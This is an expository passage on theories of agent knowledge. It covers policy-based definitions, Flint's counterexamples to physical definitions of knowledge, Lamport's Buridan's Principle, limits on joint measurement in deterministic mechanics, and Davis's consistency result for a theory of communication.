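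Suppose we choose a policy from P for each possible answer. The agent knows the fact if, whichever policies we choose, P also contains the policy of following the one chosen for the true answer.

Suppose that the robot can turn left or right, and that P contains every policy that keeps the same action throughout each of the 256 stretches. The policy that follows "always turn left" for positions below 1/2 and "always turn right" for the others is in P, because no stretch crosses 1/2. The same is true of any other two policies in P combined this way, so the robot knows whether x is below 1/2. If we replace 1/2 with 1/3, the combined policy changes action within a stretch and is not in P. John Wentworth similarly describes information as a constraint on choice in a comment on Alex Flint's essay *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021). For example, a medieval smith who cannot distinguish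 two kinds of iron has to treat them alike.

This definition can take computation into account. If the door's display could show any product of two 300-digit primes, the robot could type any given number, but it could not carry out the policy of always typing the right one, so it does not know the code. But if the display shows the same number in every environment, the question "what is the code?" has only one possible answer. The combined policy is then the policy chosen for that answer, so the robot trivially knows the code.

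The definition has other odd results. An agent with only one available policy knows everything. An agent that could choose either of two actions cannot know which it will take, because one of the combined policies would be to take the first action exactly when it takes the second, which is impossible. An agent with more options can also know less. Suppose that a hidden number is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and that an agent has time to find out whether it is even or whether it is above 2, but not both. The agent cannot carry out the policy "if the number is odd, turn left, and if it is even, turn left only if it is above 2". By this definition, it does not know whether the number is even, although an agent that can find out only that does know it. The definition also leaves open what it means that an agent "could" carry out a policy, which is hard to explain for a machine whose program already determines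 what it will do.

### Four definitions and their counterexamples

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, wanted a physical definition that would show, for instance, whether a robot vacuum cleaner had built up a detailed understanding of the people it lived with. The definition could not rely on the machine's own reports, since these might be deceptive. Flint describes four attempts, each with a counterexample:

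- *Resemblance.* Knowledge accumulates in a region as it comes to look more like its surroundings, as a paper map does. But a map in computer memory looks nothing like the land.
- *Mutual information.* Knowledge accumulates as the state of the region reveals more about the state of everything else. But light from the Earth leaves a great deal of such information on a rock in orbit.
- *Mutual information in a digital system.* This counts only information in states like a computer's 0s and 1s. But a camera that records everything would then gain more knowledge than a person who forgets the details but can build models and act on them.
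- *Action.* Knowledge accumulates as an agent's actions become more closely fitted to its actual environment. But a ship's crew may draw an accurate map of a coast and then sink before anybody uses it.

For the last definition, Flint proposes a test with a go-kart. A computer uses a camera to plan a turn, then steers the kart into a right-hand bend. If someone could suddenly replace the bend with a left-hand one, the kart would do worse than if it had approached a left-hand bend from the start. The difference measures how much it had learned about the original bend. A kart that drives straight until it hits a wall would do no worse after the swap, even if it had recorded everything on a hard drive, so it has learned nothing by this test.

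For the robot at the door, the test measures commitment to a particular environment but does not show how much the robot has worked out. Suppose someone changes both the display and the lock to 8,051 (83 × 97) after the robot has stored the first number. If the robot does not look again, it will eventually type 89 and fail, whether or not it had started dividing before the change. If both numbers have 600 digits, it fails even without the change, so by this test it does not know the number, although it could repeat every digit.

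The sunken ship is a weaker counterexample than the rock or the camera. In another comment on Flint's essay, Charlie Steiner suggests that we count the map as knowledge because we expect that somebody could read it. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's idea of translation makes this more precise. A sailor can easily turn the map into a safe course, while no feasible process could turn the surface of the rock into an account of human affairs. On this view, whether a physical state contains knowledge depends on who might use it, for what purpose, and with how much computing power. This does not give Flint the definition he was looking for, one that works without first deciding what counts as an agent.

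### Choices that cannot meet a deadline

Until now, the robot's sensor has always turned a position into a whole number. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that no physical device can be guaranteed to do this within a fixed time. The name comes from an old problem about an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

The bales are at the two ends of the one-metre track, and Aₜ(x) is the ass's position at time t if it starts at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that Aₜ(x) is a continuous function of x, so a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small difference to the ass's position at time t. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between, so from some starting points the ass is still between the bales at time t. By continuity, these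 points include an interval. This is true for any t, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

The same argument applies to any device that has to choose between separate options based on a continuous quantity. More precise measurement would not solve the problem, because the problem arises even when either option is acceptable. The ass would be happy with either bale, and a driver at a railway crossing may have just enough time to cross, so that both crossing and waiting would be safe, and still hesitate until the train arrives.

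Lamport considers several ways to avoid this problem. The driver could wait whenever he cannot decide, but he must then decide whether he can decide. Random vibration makes it hard to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball lands at random, vibration is as likely to keep it up as to make it fall. Quantum mechanics seems more promising, because a measurement of an electron's spin always gives one of two results. But to get the result in a fixed time, one has to confine the electron to a limited region at the start. By the uncertainty principle, it may then move so fast that it passes between the two detectors. Lamport offers this as an illustration and does not claim a general proof for quantum mechanics.

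*On the Glitch Phenomenon* recalls how hard it was in the 1970s to convince people of the argument. They thought continuity was irrelevant to a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, because it has only two stable states. But a ball on a hill between two valleys also has only two stable places to rest, and it can stay near the top for a long time. If 0 volts represents 0 and 5 volts represents 1, a circuit that reads a signal while it is changing may produce 2.5 volts, which some circuits will treat as 0 and others as 1. Mendler and Stroup note that both theory and laboratory work have shown that many simple discrete behaviours have no continuous implementation in bounded time.

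Computers work anyway, because most of their decisions do not start from a continuous range. A register that has settled is close to 0 or 5 volts, and a continuous process can treat these two separate ranges differently. The difficulty arises when a machine takes input from outside, as the robot's sensor does. Even then, the probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time. If it halved every nanosecond, it would be below 10⁻¹⁵ after 50 nanoseconds.

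The principle cannot be tested directly, since no experiment can show that a decision would take unlimited time. Lamport concludes that, in practice, some decisions may take much longer than expected. A test circuit designed to find the points of indecision can make a device that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds. The robot's division into 256 exact cells is therefore an idealization, though a very good one. At some positions near each boundary, the sensor has not yet settled on a number when the robot has to act.

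### Quantities that an agent cannot measure together

The laws of motion may also limit what an agent can learn. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) studies a simplified version of classical mechanics in which the agent is a physical system like any other. Each system has positions and momenta, but the agent has direct access only to its own positions, which work like pointers on a dial. To measure an object, the agent interacts with it so that a pointer's final position reveals a value the object had before the interaction.

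In their example, a pointer measures an object's position:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object's position | q | q |
| Object's momentum | p | p − P |
| Pointer's position | 0 | q |
| Pointer's momentum | P | P |

The pointer now shows q, but the object's momentum has changed by an unknown amount P. If the agent uses a second pointer to measure the momentum, that pointer shows p − P instead of p, and the measurement shifts the object's position by an unknown amount. The agent ends up knowing both position and momentum between the two measurements, but not both before the first or after the second.

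Fankhauser and colleagues prove that an agent can measure several quantities together if and only if the Poisson bracket of each pair is zero. For two quantities that are sums of multiples of positions and momenta, the bracket is a sum with one term for each position and its matching momentum. That term is the first quantity's coefficient of the position times the second's coefficient of the momentum, minus the same product with the two quantities exchanged. For the position and momentum of one object, the bracket is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, so no agent can measure both together. For two objects, the difference in position, q₁ − q₂, and the total momentum, p₁ + p₂, have the bracket 1 − 1 = 0, so an agent can measure both together.

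The result depends on what the agent can access. If it knew P, it could correct for the disturbance. It could try to find P with another pointer, but this would disturb the first pointer by an amount that depends on the new one's unknown momentum, and so on without end. An agent that could directly observe its complete physical state would escape the limit. The result also assumes that the agent starts with no information about the object.

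Robert Spekkens assumed the same limit on knowledge in 2004, in a theory that reproduces many features of quantum mechanics. Fankhauser and colleagues derive it from deterministic laws and a restriction on the agent. Their laws are only a small part of classical mechanics, but they are enough to separate what is true in a world from what an agent in that world could find out. Each world fixes both the position and the momentum of an object, yet no agent of this kind can narrow its information cell to that world alone by measuring. It can gather evidence about either quantity but cannot always combine the two, although topological models of evidence require that it can.

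### A theory of agents that is consistent with physics

Davis's possible-worlds theory of communication says very little about agents' bodies. Davis proves that it is consistent when combined with any "acceptable" physical theory. Such a theory does not mention knowledge or the content of messages, and it has a model that meets these conditions:

- Clock times are the positive integers, so time advances in ticks and has a beginning.
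- Davis's axioms about time and action are true. For example, every action takes some time, and every timeline has a situation for each clock time.
- Everything in the physical theory is true.
- Whenever an agent can communicate with another, it can do so in arbitrarily many ways that are physically indistinguishable.
- Physical relations between several situations hold only if those situations are all on one timeline.

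Almost any physical theory can meet the condition about indistinguishable messages, because one can take a model of the theory and make infinitely many copies of whatever follows each act of communication. Davis suspects that the condition about timelines is unnecessary but could not prove the theorem without it. A second theorem lets one add rules about what agents perceive and what they know at the start.

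The proof assumes discrete time because Davis builds the model one moment at a time, and continuous time has no next moment. The proof still works in continuous time if agents can begin to communicate only at whole-number times, and Davis conjectures that this restriction is not needed. Dropping the assumption that time has a beginning looks much harder, because the construction would have nowhere to start.

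The theorem shows that the axioms do not contradict physics, but not that a physical agent could satisfy them. Under Davis's axioms, a robot that knew the display and the rule of the 600-digit door could tell another robot the code, although neither could type it. The theory also separates the content of a message from its physical form. Real messages with different contents must differ physically for the hearer to tell them apart, and longer messages usually take longer to send. The axioms do not rule out such effects, but Davis has not shown that the axioms are consistent with them. The theory also does not cover most mail, because it requires agents to know when a message began and when it was complete.

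A theory that included the physical form of messages would have to describe quoted strings as well as contents. Philosophers of language distinguish the locutionary act of producing certain words from the illocutionary act of informing somebody with them, and Davis's theory covers only the second. He regards a general and consistent theory of both as the most important goal in the field. Such a theory would be closer to real speech, because speakers send finite strings, may word the same content in different ways, and cannot send a numeral they have not worked out.

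But strings can also describe strings, and Davis expects this to produce worse paradoxes than the one about misled situations. Limiting the length of messages would not prevent them, because a message as short as "You will never know that this message is true" is enough to produce the knower paradox.
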